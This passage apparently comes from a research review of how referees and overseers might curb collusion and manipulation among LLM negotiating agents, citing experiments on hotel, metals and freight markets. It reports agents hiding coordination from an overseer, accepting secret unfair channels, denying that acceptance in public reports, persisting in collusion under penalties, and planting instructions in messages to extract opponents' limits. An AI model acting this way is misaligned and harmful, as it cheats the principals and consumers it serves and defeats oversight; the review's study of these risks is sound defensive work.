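Without the pressure, the overseer lowered the average price by more than $4. The sellers began by discussing prices openly and soon triggered the message limit. After that, they often kept trying to coordinate, and some planned messages that would look innocent. But their asking prices diverged, and a separate model scored their private reasoning as less coordinated in later rounds.

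The overseer made almost no difference when the sellers' agents were under pressure to make a profit. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on an overseer, because a hotel chain may well tell its agent to protect margins. The high prices alone aren't proof of collusion, since each seller could have refused to discount on its own, but the coordination scores rose as well.

It is also unclear which part of the referee kept prices low. The watched version combined a warning, an overseer and a message limit, and prices were almost as low when the sellers couldn't send messages at all. Most of the effect may come from restricting messages, which ordinary code can do. A version with the message limit but no overseer would help to settle this.

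Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive benchmark, but with five lots for sale and five buyers, any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand. A fall to $86 could therefore mean that the referee weakened a cartel, or that it put sellers at a disadvantage by watching only their side.

### Offers of secret help

The overseer in that experiment could read every message. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would accept a channel that others couldn't see. In four-player games, they offered twelve models a tool, either a private channel to another player or private hints on strategy. In the standard offer, they told agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty, and a tool became active only if the agent's chosen partner also agreed.

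Ten of the twelve models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. The smaller models received 500 offers of each tool and the larger ones 100. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

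Warnings had a large effect on some models. When the offer included an ethical warning, acceptance fell to 16% or less among the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted between 55% and 100% of offers. Adding a warning about penalties, such as disqualification, lowered those three models' acceptance rates to between 33% and 65%, but raised Mixtral's from zero to 52%. However, someone trying to recruit the traveller's agent into a secret deal has no reason to include a warning.

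The researchers then had four small models play with the tools. In a bluffing card game, players with the private channel challenged others' claims in 31% of cases, compared with 98% without it. Their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32. Nearly three-quarters of the secret messages included a promise not to challenge the partner.

No referee policed these games, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have detected the alliances. It does show that an overseer who reads only the official channel could miss them. Asking the agents may not help either, since some newer models denied accepting a tool when only their public report was visible. A platform that carries every message can refuse to provide private channels, but it can't stop the hotels' agents from communicating elsewhere.

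### Breaking up collusion after it forms

A referee that catches two agents colluding could remove the reward for colluding, fine the agents or have one replaced. *Sticky Collusion* compares these responses in the work-checking game that Luo and colleagues used to test their training method. In that game, the rule forbids accepting the other agent's work without its complete log, but the log doesn't fit in a message, and accepting usually earns more points.

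Joshua Adrian Cahyono's study used 15 pairs of agents from each of three models. Each pair played until both agents had accepted without the log in two rounds. Cahyono saved the pair's history at that point and resumed from it many times with different changes, for 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
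|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was 10 points, which is more than agents gained on average by accepting without the log in earlier runs of this game with another model. An agent that compared the penalty with the gain would therefore switch, but most of these agents didn't, at least in the four rounds they had to adjust. Explaining the penalty helped GPT-6-Luna a great deal and the others much less. A referee that relies on fines should therefore explain them, but even then it shouldn't assume that the agents will respond.

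Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion only if the reward also stopped. When it did stop, the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining colluder still accepted without the log in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept without the log too. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion formed again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

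The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and then tested them with planted faulty work, the colluders accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They did not need a penalty or an overseer. If agents keep breaking a rule, a referee's designers should therefore check whether the agents can obey it. This won't help with three hotels that keep prices high because doing so is profitable.

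Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment in two simulated markets. Even new agents didn't price competitively in these markets, so Cahyono couldn't tell whether high prices were persistent collusion or the models' normal behaviour.

### Whether there is a cartel to break

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tests whether sellers are enforcing a high price by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Suppose two hotels both charge $200, and in the copy one drops to $180. The hotels are enforcing the high price if the other then cuts its own price enough to make the discount unprofitable, but not if it stays at $200 and the discount is profitable.

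The researchers used this test to study what training teaches a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in a pricing game with two sellers. The result depended on the rival it trained against:

- Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level and ignored what the other seller did.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high, but not to punish a rival's cuts.
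- Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

An observer might not be able to tell agents trained against the copying rival from those trained against the undercutting rival by their prices and profits. When each agent played against its own copy, both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when one agent cut its price by 10%, its profit rose in the pair trained against the copying rival and fell in the pair trained against the undercutting rival.

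The enforcement was also weak. Copies trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% could still be profitable. None of the models learned on its own to start a price war, which would have deterred the rival.

These results affect which remedy to choose. If nobody is enforcing the price, admitting one hotel that wants to discount might be enough to bring prices down. If the hotels match every discount, a newcomer has less to gain from discounting, and the referee has to address the matching.

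The researchers also tested models that they had prompted but not trained. Of the nine in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. The models' words were a poor guide to their actions. Several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. An overseer that scores language could therefore accuse harmless sellers and miss those that collude silently.

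A referee can't easily run this test on a live market, because it would need working copies of the hotels' agents. It could instead require the agents to take part in a simulated market, much as Riemer and colleagues propose for certification.

### Changing the market

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied a way to discourage collusion without having to prove it. An online marketplace shows sellers more prominently when they cut their prices, which gives colluding sellers a stronger incentive to undercut each other.

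For example, suppose two hotels spend $100 on each occupied room, charge $190 and split 60 guests a night. Each earns 30 × $90 = $2,700. If one drops its price to $185 and attracts three extra guests, it earns 33 × $85 = $2,805, and the extra $105 is hardly worth a price war. If the platform instead sends all 60 guests to the cheaper hotel, that hotel earns 60 × $85 = $5,100.

The hotels can respond by taking turns. Each night, one charges $189 and gets all the guests while the other stays at $190, and the next night they swap. Each then averages $2,670 a night, only $30 less than before. To prevent this, the platform could require a hotel to beat the last winning price by $10 to take the top place, and remove the current holder from that place if it raises its price, so that every turn would cost the hotels $10 a room.

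Johnson and colleagues find in theory that even simple steering rules, which need little information, can strongly benefit consumers when sellers are patient and want to collude. But when they simulated sellers using Q-learning programs, which learn prices by trial and error, achieving these gains could require more complex rules that consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Those rules lowered prices by making it harder for the programs to rotate customers and split the profits.

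Unequal treatment has drawbacks. In the example, a hotel whose heating bill doubled would lose the top place if it raised its price, even if it had never colluded. The rule also favours cheap rooms over good ones. And Q-learning programs are much simpler than language models, which might find other ways to share customers.

### Borrowing from human institutions

Governments have fought cartels for more than a century. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts their methods into five families and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

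| Method | Human example | Version for agents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion | Fines, loss of tools, suspension | An owner can relaunch the agent under a new name |
| Leniency | The truck maker MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent to report | False reports, and agents that collude without recognising it |
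| Monitoring | Regulators screen bids for suspicious patterns | Message logs, AI overseers, random audits | Similar agents may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | A fourth mobile operator entered the French market and disrupted coordination | New entrants, mixed models, sealed bids | Limits on communication also block useful cooperation |
| Governance | Agencies rotate staff so that regulators don't grow too close to an industry | Independent audits, rotating overseers | People can't review millions of interactions |

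Leniency may be particularly promising because it directly weakens the enforcement of collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee under which a platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. Each seller then has less to fear from discounting. In theory the platform never has to pay, because the guarantee makes sellers compete from the start. But sellers might learn to stage price wars to collect the money.

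The paper surveys options without testing them, and it leaves several problems unsolved, including attribution. If three hotels stop discounting and all use the same developer's model, the cause could be the model's training, the hotels' instructions or the agents' experience with each other. A referee could fine the hotels whatever the cause, which would give them a reason to choose their agents carefully. But Idowu and colleagues warn that this may punish organisations for behaviour they never programmed.

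A company can also cheaply copy, retrain or restart an agent, so a suspended agent can return the next day with a clean record. Attaching the record and any deposit to the hotel instead of its agent would help, as long as the hotel can't easily register as a new company. In *Sticky Collusion*, wiping the agents' memory was one of the few things that stopped them from colluding, so a restart could stop an agent from colluding but also destroy evidence of what it did.

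The third problem is telling collusion from cooperation. Hotels may all raise their prices at Christmas because more people want rooms. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent also need some cooperation to reach any deal. A referee needs to know how honest agents would behave in the same conditions, and in new markets perhaps nobody knows that.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different developers, arguing that similar agents coordinate more easily. The evidence for this is mixed. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture. The intervals overlapped, so it's hard to say that mixing helped. In *Sticky Collusion*, agents built on different models usually learned to collude with each other while the reward lasted.

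### Collusion with the referee

All of this assumes that the referee wants to stop collusion. In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole modelled a supervisor who might collude with a worker against their employer. The employer can't observe how productive the worker's conditions are, but the supervisor sometimes finds proof. The supervisor can hide the proof but can't forge it. A worker who would lose money if the employer learned the truth may therefore pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

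Suppose the hotel overstates its floor to an arbiter by $60, which costs the traveller $30. She hires an inspector, who finds proof of the true floor. The hotel would pay the inspector up to $30 to hide the proof. She can promise the inspector $30 for it, but then she saves nothing. If secret payments are difficult, so that a $30 bribe is worth only $15 to the inspector, a reward of just over $15 is enough and she keeps the rest of the $30.

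Tirole showed that the employer can do as well with a contract that leaves no reason for bribes as with any contract that allows them. But preventing bribes costs the employer something, so supervision is less valuable. A referee's designers should therefore make secret payments difficult and limit the information the referee could hide. An arbiter with public, attested code is less able to favour the hotel than an AI judge, although its operator could still leak the traveller's ceiling.

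The company that runs an AI judge could benefit from a bribe, even though the judge itself has no use for one in the ordinary sense. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who improve the agents' performance not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. None of the experiments above gave the overseer or its operator anything to gain by siding with the sellers. *Sticky Collusion* lists the capture of an auditor as future work.

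The referee's interests can also align with the sellers' without any secret agreement. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform that ranks products from six sellers for a consumer's shopping agent. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on payments from sellers. The sellers choose how much to pay and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the agent's biases, such as a preference for products near the top of a list.

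The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, and Affonso repeated the simulation 100 times for each condition. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learned | Change in consumer surplus from a fair market |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Consumers lost more than twice the 17.4% they would have lost if the two effects had added up. This happened because the platform decided which products got the best positions, and the sellers' descriptions worked best in those positions. When the platform ranked by quality, the same descriptions did no harm. The better sellers earned higher margins and could afford more persuasive descriptions, which steered the agent towards good products.

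In a further test, Affonso fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their tactics helped consumers slightly when payments counted for up to two-thirds of the ranking, but harmed them severely when only payments counted. A fixed rule that reserves part of the ranking for quality could make the sellers' tactics much less dangerous, though a partly paid ranking might still hurt consumers even without those tactics.

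It is debatable whether this is collusion. The platform and sellers don't communicate, and each would behave this way whatever the others did. Nobody punishes a party that stops, so it isn't a cartel in the sense of *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. The harm to the consumer is the same, but a detector that looks for coordination would find none. Removing the shopping agent's biases eliminated the effect, which is a reason to build better agents.

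The simulation's main limitation is that the shopping agent was a formula. Affonso chose the formula's biases to match measurements of real models, but a real agent might learn from bad purchases or respond to a warning from its owner.

### Two agents against their principals

Researchers have tested referees mainly against collusion between rivals on the same side of a market. Besides the AI overseer in the metals market, the best example is the system of fines that nearly eliminated severe market division between simulated firms. The penalties in *Sticky Collusion* targeted agents that stopped checking each other's work. The evidence on collusion with a referee comes from Tirole's theory and Affonso's simulation.

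Much less is known about a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that work together. The closest evidence is an informal post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, which describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and thirteen models. The agents could exchange private messages. A language model read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for seller cartels and other suspicious conduct. Depending on the agents' model, between 19% and 75% of games scored 7 or more.

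When the agents couldn't message others on their own side, some sellers arranged prices with buyers. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer agreed on prices in advance and repeated the arrangement six times. But these pairs were trying to profit at their rivals' expense, so their own principals probably gained. The post gives selected examples, and no referee tried to stop the pairs.

There seems to be no published experiment in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent collude against their own principals. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* records related failures, such as asking the principal to approve an amount that the other side never offered. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* covers an agent that makes concessions in a document after withholding them in conversation. Both measure one agent's loyalty, and an agent that fails its principal may lack ability rather than be colluding.

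An experiment could start with cases where no deal should happen. If the traveller will pay at most $900 and the hotel will accept no less than $910, a deal at $905 costs each of them $5. Researchers could offer both agents a bonus for closing deals, much as human brokers earn commission, and see how often they agree anyway. Only some pairs would have a private channel. Researchers would run each version under four conditions: no referee, a message checker, an arbiter that knows the true limits, and an AI judge.

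The experiment would need control groups to distinguish collusion from incompetence. Agents without the bonus would show how often bad deals happen by mistake. The researchers could also copy a negotiation midway, replace one agent with a loyal one and see whether the other starts to defend its principal again. If it does, the original pair was probably relying on each other.

The arbiter should block every deal at $905, so the harder cases are those where a deal is possible. With limits of $1,000 and $910, the agents could agree on $999 in return for a favour to the developer of the traveller's agent. That price is within both limits, but it gives the traveller only $1 of a possible $90. A message checker would have no basis for rejecting it, and an AI judge might not detect the collusion. The experiment should also include a judge whose operator earns a commission on each completed deal,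 since many real platforms are paid that way.

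## Do referees prevent manipulation and unfair deals?

A traveller may pay $999 for a room that the hotel would have sold for $910 because her own agent betrayed her, because the hotel's agent deceived hers, or because the hotel's agent is better at bargaining. The price is legal in all three cases, so a referee that checks only the price can't tell them apart. How much a referee can prevent depends on what other information it has.

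| Harm | Example | What the referee would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Terms beyond a private limit | The traveller's agent accepts $1,050 | Her ceiling |
| Planted instruction | A room description contains a command to her agent | Which text is a command |
| Lie about a private fact | The hotel's agent invents a rival guest | The hotel's bookings |
| Superior skill | The hotel's agent talks hers up to $999 | Both limits, and what counts as a fair split |

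### Deals beyond the limit

Breaches of a private limit are the easiest of these harms to block. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Stanford HAI article, measured how often agents commit them when only a prompt rule forbids it. Nine language models negotiated over electronics, cars and homes, each playing buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget no deal should happen.

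Buyers exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B). Sellers accepted prices below their cost at rates from 0.31% (o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B). Every buyer that overspent had a budget below the retail price.

A spending cap at the payment service would have stopped every overspend, and a similar check on the seller's side would have stopped the below-cost sales. Neither check would have caught another mistake that Zhu and colleagues found, in which some buyers revealed their generous budgets and then paid more than the retail price. Those purchases were within budget, so blocking them requires a separate rule against paying more than the list price. Cognizant's arbiter has this rule built in.

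Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. This is a reason to give the spending limit to the payment service instead of the agent, so that the agent can't reveal the limit or bargain less hard because of it. The drawback is that the agent may waste time negotiating for rooms its principal can't afford.

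Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, one side accepted a money-losing contract in 19.2% of negotiations with the cheapest, oldest models, 0.6% with mid-range models and none with the flagships.

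The failures were concentrated in two models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted a losing contract in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that does reason, accepted one in 2.9%. Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue.

Even when flagships faced flagships from other companies, three of the 1,440 negotiations ended in a losing contract, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. That is a good record for a negotiator, but it would mean about 2,000 losing contracts in a million negotiations. A seller's check is a line of code that compares the payment with the cost of production, so there is little reason to go without one. However, the check requires the seller's limit, so someone other than the seller must also keep that limit secret.

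### Planted instructions and invented facts

Manipulation has no such simple remedy. In a competition run by MIT researchers, 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent then bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) first reported on about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in June 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

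One competition entry hid instructions in its messages that got other agents to disclose the offers they were prepared to make. It then pushed back whenever they proposed something worse than they had disclosed. No other entry was better at claiming value. Its author worked for a company that builds negotiating software for large corporations, so the technique was likely to spread beyond the competition.

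After each negotiation, the agents rated each other, and this entry's ratings were in the bottom 4%. The competition counted ratings towards the final ranking, which kept the entry from winning. A marketplace could also use ratings as a mild penalty. But low ratings don't prove cheating, because an honest agent that refuses to make concessions may get them too. They also come too late for the traveller, who has already revealed the most she would pay.

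Agents can punish open hostility without a referee. According to MIT Sloan, another entry had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and its opponents often walked away. Charm was harder to resist. An entry called "Therapist 2.0" built rapport, listened carefully and used what it learned to get as much as it could, and rules are unlikely to ban listening.

All the agents in the first report ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that did worst in Liang and Xu's study, so the success of planted instructions is weak evidence about stronger models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared several models in simulated markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Customers' agents searched for a business, asked questions and paid. Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories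 about competitors or planted instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the more forceful planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. The fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open models.

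This is encouraging for people who would rely on better agents. But a fixed set of tricks is easier to resist than an opponent who keeps trying new ones, and a traveller with a cheap agent doesn't benefit at all.

The study's results are less encouraging for message rules. Microsoft's market had a kind of referee, because a central system carried all the messages, orders had to list items and prices in a set format, and each payment had to name the offer it accepted. None of this stopped the manipulation, because the business descriptions were free text.

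A referee could also check some claims. For example, it could look for a restaurant's award on the awarding body's list and delete the claim if the award wasn't there. A hotel's claim that another guest wants the same room is harder to check, because the only record is in the hotel's own booking system.

### The first offer wins

Bansal and colleagues found another problem that involves no deception. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3% when hiring contractors. If the traveller's agent behaves like this, the hotel whose software replies first gets her booking, regardless of the quality of its room.

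Here a referee might help a lot with little effort by holding all the offers until a closing time and then releasing them together in random order. The same study gives some reason to expect this to work. When agents received a list of three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each about equally often, while Qwen3-4B favoured whichever came third. The stronger models therefore seem to handle a list better than offers that arrive one at a time. This result may not carry over from search listings to actual offers, but that would be easy to test.

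The list would also have to be short. Increasing the number of businesses a search returned from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare (the total value customers got minus what they paid) by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

### When the other agent is simply better

An agent can also lose badly to an honest opponent, as the weaker agents did in Project Deal. Zhu and colleagues report that sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of the sale price. The seller's costs stay the same, so its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

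Liang and Xu show that negotiating with a flagship model does not guarantee a good share of the gains from a deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 66.7% of the gains when it bought from other companies' flagships and 47.9% when it sold to them. Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% as a seller. Almost all of these contracts were profitable for both sides, so a referee that blocks deals in which one side loses money would have approved them.

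The split depended most on how patient the prompts told each agent to be, and both agents knew both patience levels. A principal can therefore gain or lose a lot through this one setting, and a firm that bargains every day will learn to choose it better than someone who books one holiday a year.

An arbiter avoids this problem if both sides report their limits honestly, but a referee that leaves the price to the agents has no obvious reason to object to a 73–27 split. It could set a maximum share, but it would need to know both sides' true limits to calculate the shares.

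### Taking away the free text

If an agent can be manipulated through ordinary language, a designer can keep ordinary language from reaching it. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes two filters that do this for a personal assistant.

One filter screens incoming messages. A language model converts each message from the other side into a structured form, and ordinary code then checks that every field uses approved vocabulary and the right type of data. The code replaces any remaining free text with a meaningless label. If the hotel writes that a sea-view room is $955, that such rooms go quickly in December, and that the traveller's agent must accept immediately, the agent might receive only "room: sea view; price: 955". A planted instruction could still confuse the language model, which reads the original message, but the worst it can produce is a wrong entry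 in an approved field.

The other filter limits what information goes out. It sits between the assistant and the user's data, has no contact with the outside agent, and applies rules about what is appropriate to share. If the assistant looks up the traveller's diary to choose dates, the filter can pass along her free dates, 22 to 27 December, and withhold her mother's hospital appointment, so the assistant can't leak the appointment.

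These filters protect one party, but a shared referee could apply the same conversion to both sides' messages. Either way, a false statement in the right format gets through. If the form has a field for the number of other interested guests, the hotel can enter 1 when the true number is 0.

Limiting agents to a form has a drawback, because conversation is often useful. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the stronger models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items. That rule ignored amenities such as parking, which the agents could ask about. A form can also cover parking, but only if its designer thinks to include it.

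Removing the conversation doesn't make bargaining even either. Liang and Xu repeated their experiment with agents that could exchange only numbers. GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for the newer Gemini models shifted in favour of sellers. A platform that bans free text to prevent manipulation will also move money from some principals to others, and it may not know in advance who will gain and who will lose.

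### Taking away the price

Another remedy lets the agent talk but has a formula choose its offers. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed one for brokers who hire trucking companies. The broker starts near a minimum rate and moves towards a target over T rounds. Its offer in round t is

minimum + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − minimum).

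The broker makes its concessions earlier when the target is closer to the minimum. The number β sets how fast it concedes, and equals 3 divided by the gap between the target and the minimum, measured as a percentage of the minimum. If the minimum is $1,800 and the target is $1,818, the gap is 1% and β is 3, so the broker has made 79% of its concessions halfway through. If the target is $1,908, the gap is 6% and β is 0.5, so it has made 25% by then.

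Targets can change during a negotiation, for instance when the price of diesel jumps, and the formula could then produce a lower offer than the last one. Truckers take that as bad faith. The system therefore either repeats its last offer or raises it, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that its offers never fall.

They compared this system with GPT-OSS 20B, a language model that chose its own offers. The truckers were simple programs with different bargaining styles.

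| | Formula | Free language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 225 | 2,250 |
| Ended in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average saving per deal, as a share of the price range | 69.0% | 64.2% |
| Deals with truckers who barely moved | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Deals with truckers who opened very high | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Offers withdrawn per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The difference in the overall number of deals could be due to chance, but the difference in savings is too large for that. However, the savings comparison overstates the formula's advantage because it counts only completed deals, and the formula closed few deals with the two toughest kinds of trucker, which are the expensive ones. If a failed negotiation counts as a saving of zero, the two methods saved almost the same share of the range per attempt, 44.4% for the formula and 44.7% for the language model.

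The broker did no worse overall with the formula, which lost deals with tough truckers but made up for them elsewhere. Those lost deals would matter to a broker who has to move every load. The comparison of withdrawn offers is also slightly unfair, since the model's prompt didn't tell it to avoid withdrawing them.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that planted instructions can't affect the price because the formula doesn't use the trucker's messages. This protection would be useful, since GPT-OSS 20B was one of the models that were easily fooled by planted instructions in Bansal and colleagues' market. The argument follows from the design, but the experiment didn't include an attack. If truckers write in free text, a program still has to extract the price, and an attacker could target that program instead.

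A formula is also predictable. The broker's average saving per deal was 65.9% with truckers who hardly changed their offers until the last few rounds, compared with 81.1% with cooperative ones. A hotel that knew the traveller's formula could similarly hold out for a better price without lying to her agent.

### Would a deadline help?

Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, and the contracts captured 95.4% of the available gains. But the agents needed 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly calculating bargainers would have needed 1.25. Once Liang and Xu penalized delay, the agents captured only 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the perfectly calculating bargainers.

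Delay reduces a party's gain, because each round after the first multiplies it by a number below 1. If that number is 0.9, the traveller's $45 gain is worth $36.45 when the deal takes three rounds. If it is 0.4, the lowest value in the study, the gain is worth $7.20.

A referee could impose a shorter deadline, but some negotiations would then fail. Suppose each round of delay multiplies a deal's value to both sides by 0.9, and a deadline forces deals that would have closed in the third round to close in the second or fail. Each deal that still closes is worth 0.9 of its full value instead of 0.81, so the deadline raises total value only if fewer than one in ten of these deals fail. With a multiplier of 0.7, the limit is three in ten.

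The deals might also get worse. The flagship models took the most rounds, 3.25 on average, and captured 98.9% of the gains before any deduction for delay. The cheapest models took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. The flagship models seem to have used some of the extra rounds to find better contracts, although Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 98.7% in 2.45 rounds.

A deadline is also hard to make neutral. Whoever makes the last offer can say "take it or leave it", and the other side must then accept a poor deal or get nothing. The referee could toss a coin to decide who makes the last offer, which would be fair on average, but the loser would still be at a disadvantage in that negotiation.

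How much the delay matters depends on the deal. Two agents can get through three rounds in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe their penalty for delay as a stress test, not an estimate of the harm delay does in practice. For a hotel booking, the 95.4% figure is probably closer to the truth. A tight deadline makes more sense when every round waits for a manager's approval or when prices change quickly. A loose deadline is useful almost anywhere, since some of Zhu and colleagues' buyers kept asking for a discount until the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price.

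### The same attacks with and without a referee

The MIT competition included an attack but didn't test any referee against it, and the freight study didn't include an attack that would test its safeguard. A decisive experiment would expose the same agents to the same attacks with each of several referees and with no referee.

At first, a program should play the hotel. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated opponent like this in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The researchers know its private limit, urgency and bargaining policy, but the tested agent doesn't. They found that the best models now close nearly every deal that should close, but still differ in how much they gain and how well they follow the rules, so counting deals would miss most of the important differences between them.

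The simulated hotel's wording is separate from its offers, so researchers could keep its pricing policy the same and change only its messages. The hotel would be honest in one version, invent a rival guest in another, and plant an instruction in a third. Any difference in the final price would then come from the wording.

Each version would run without a referee, and then with a spending cap, a message converter, an arbiter and an AI judge built on a different model from the agents. Only some bookings would have room for a deal, at between $910 and $1,000. The researchers would record deals beyond either limit, the traveller's share of the gains, and the good deals and honest messages that the referee blocked.

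The attackers would need time to study each referee and adjust. A filter that stops known tricks may not stop new ones, and a program can't invent new tricks, so skilled testers and language models should later take over the hotel's side. The experiment would also need about 600 negotiations in each condition to reliably detect a fall in bad deals from 5% to 2%. That is more than twice as many as the freight formula had in its comparison with the language model.

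The baseline is the price the traveller pays when the hotel is honest. If she pays $955 to an honest hotel, $990 to a lying one and $957 to a lying one with a referee, the referee has prevented nearly all the manipulation. If she pays even an honest hotel $990, her agent is bad at bargaining, and a referee that only removes lies won't save her money.
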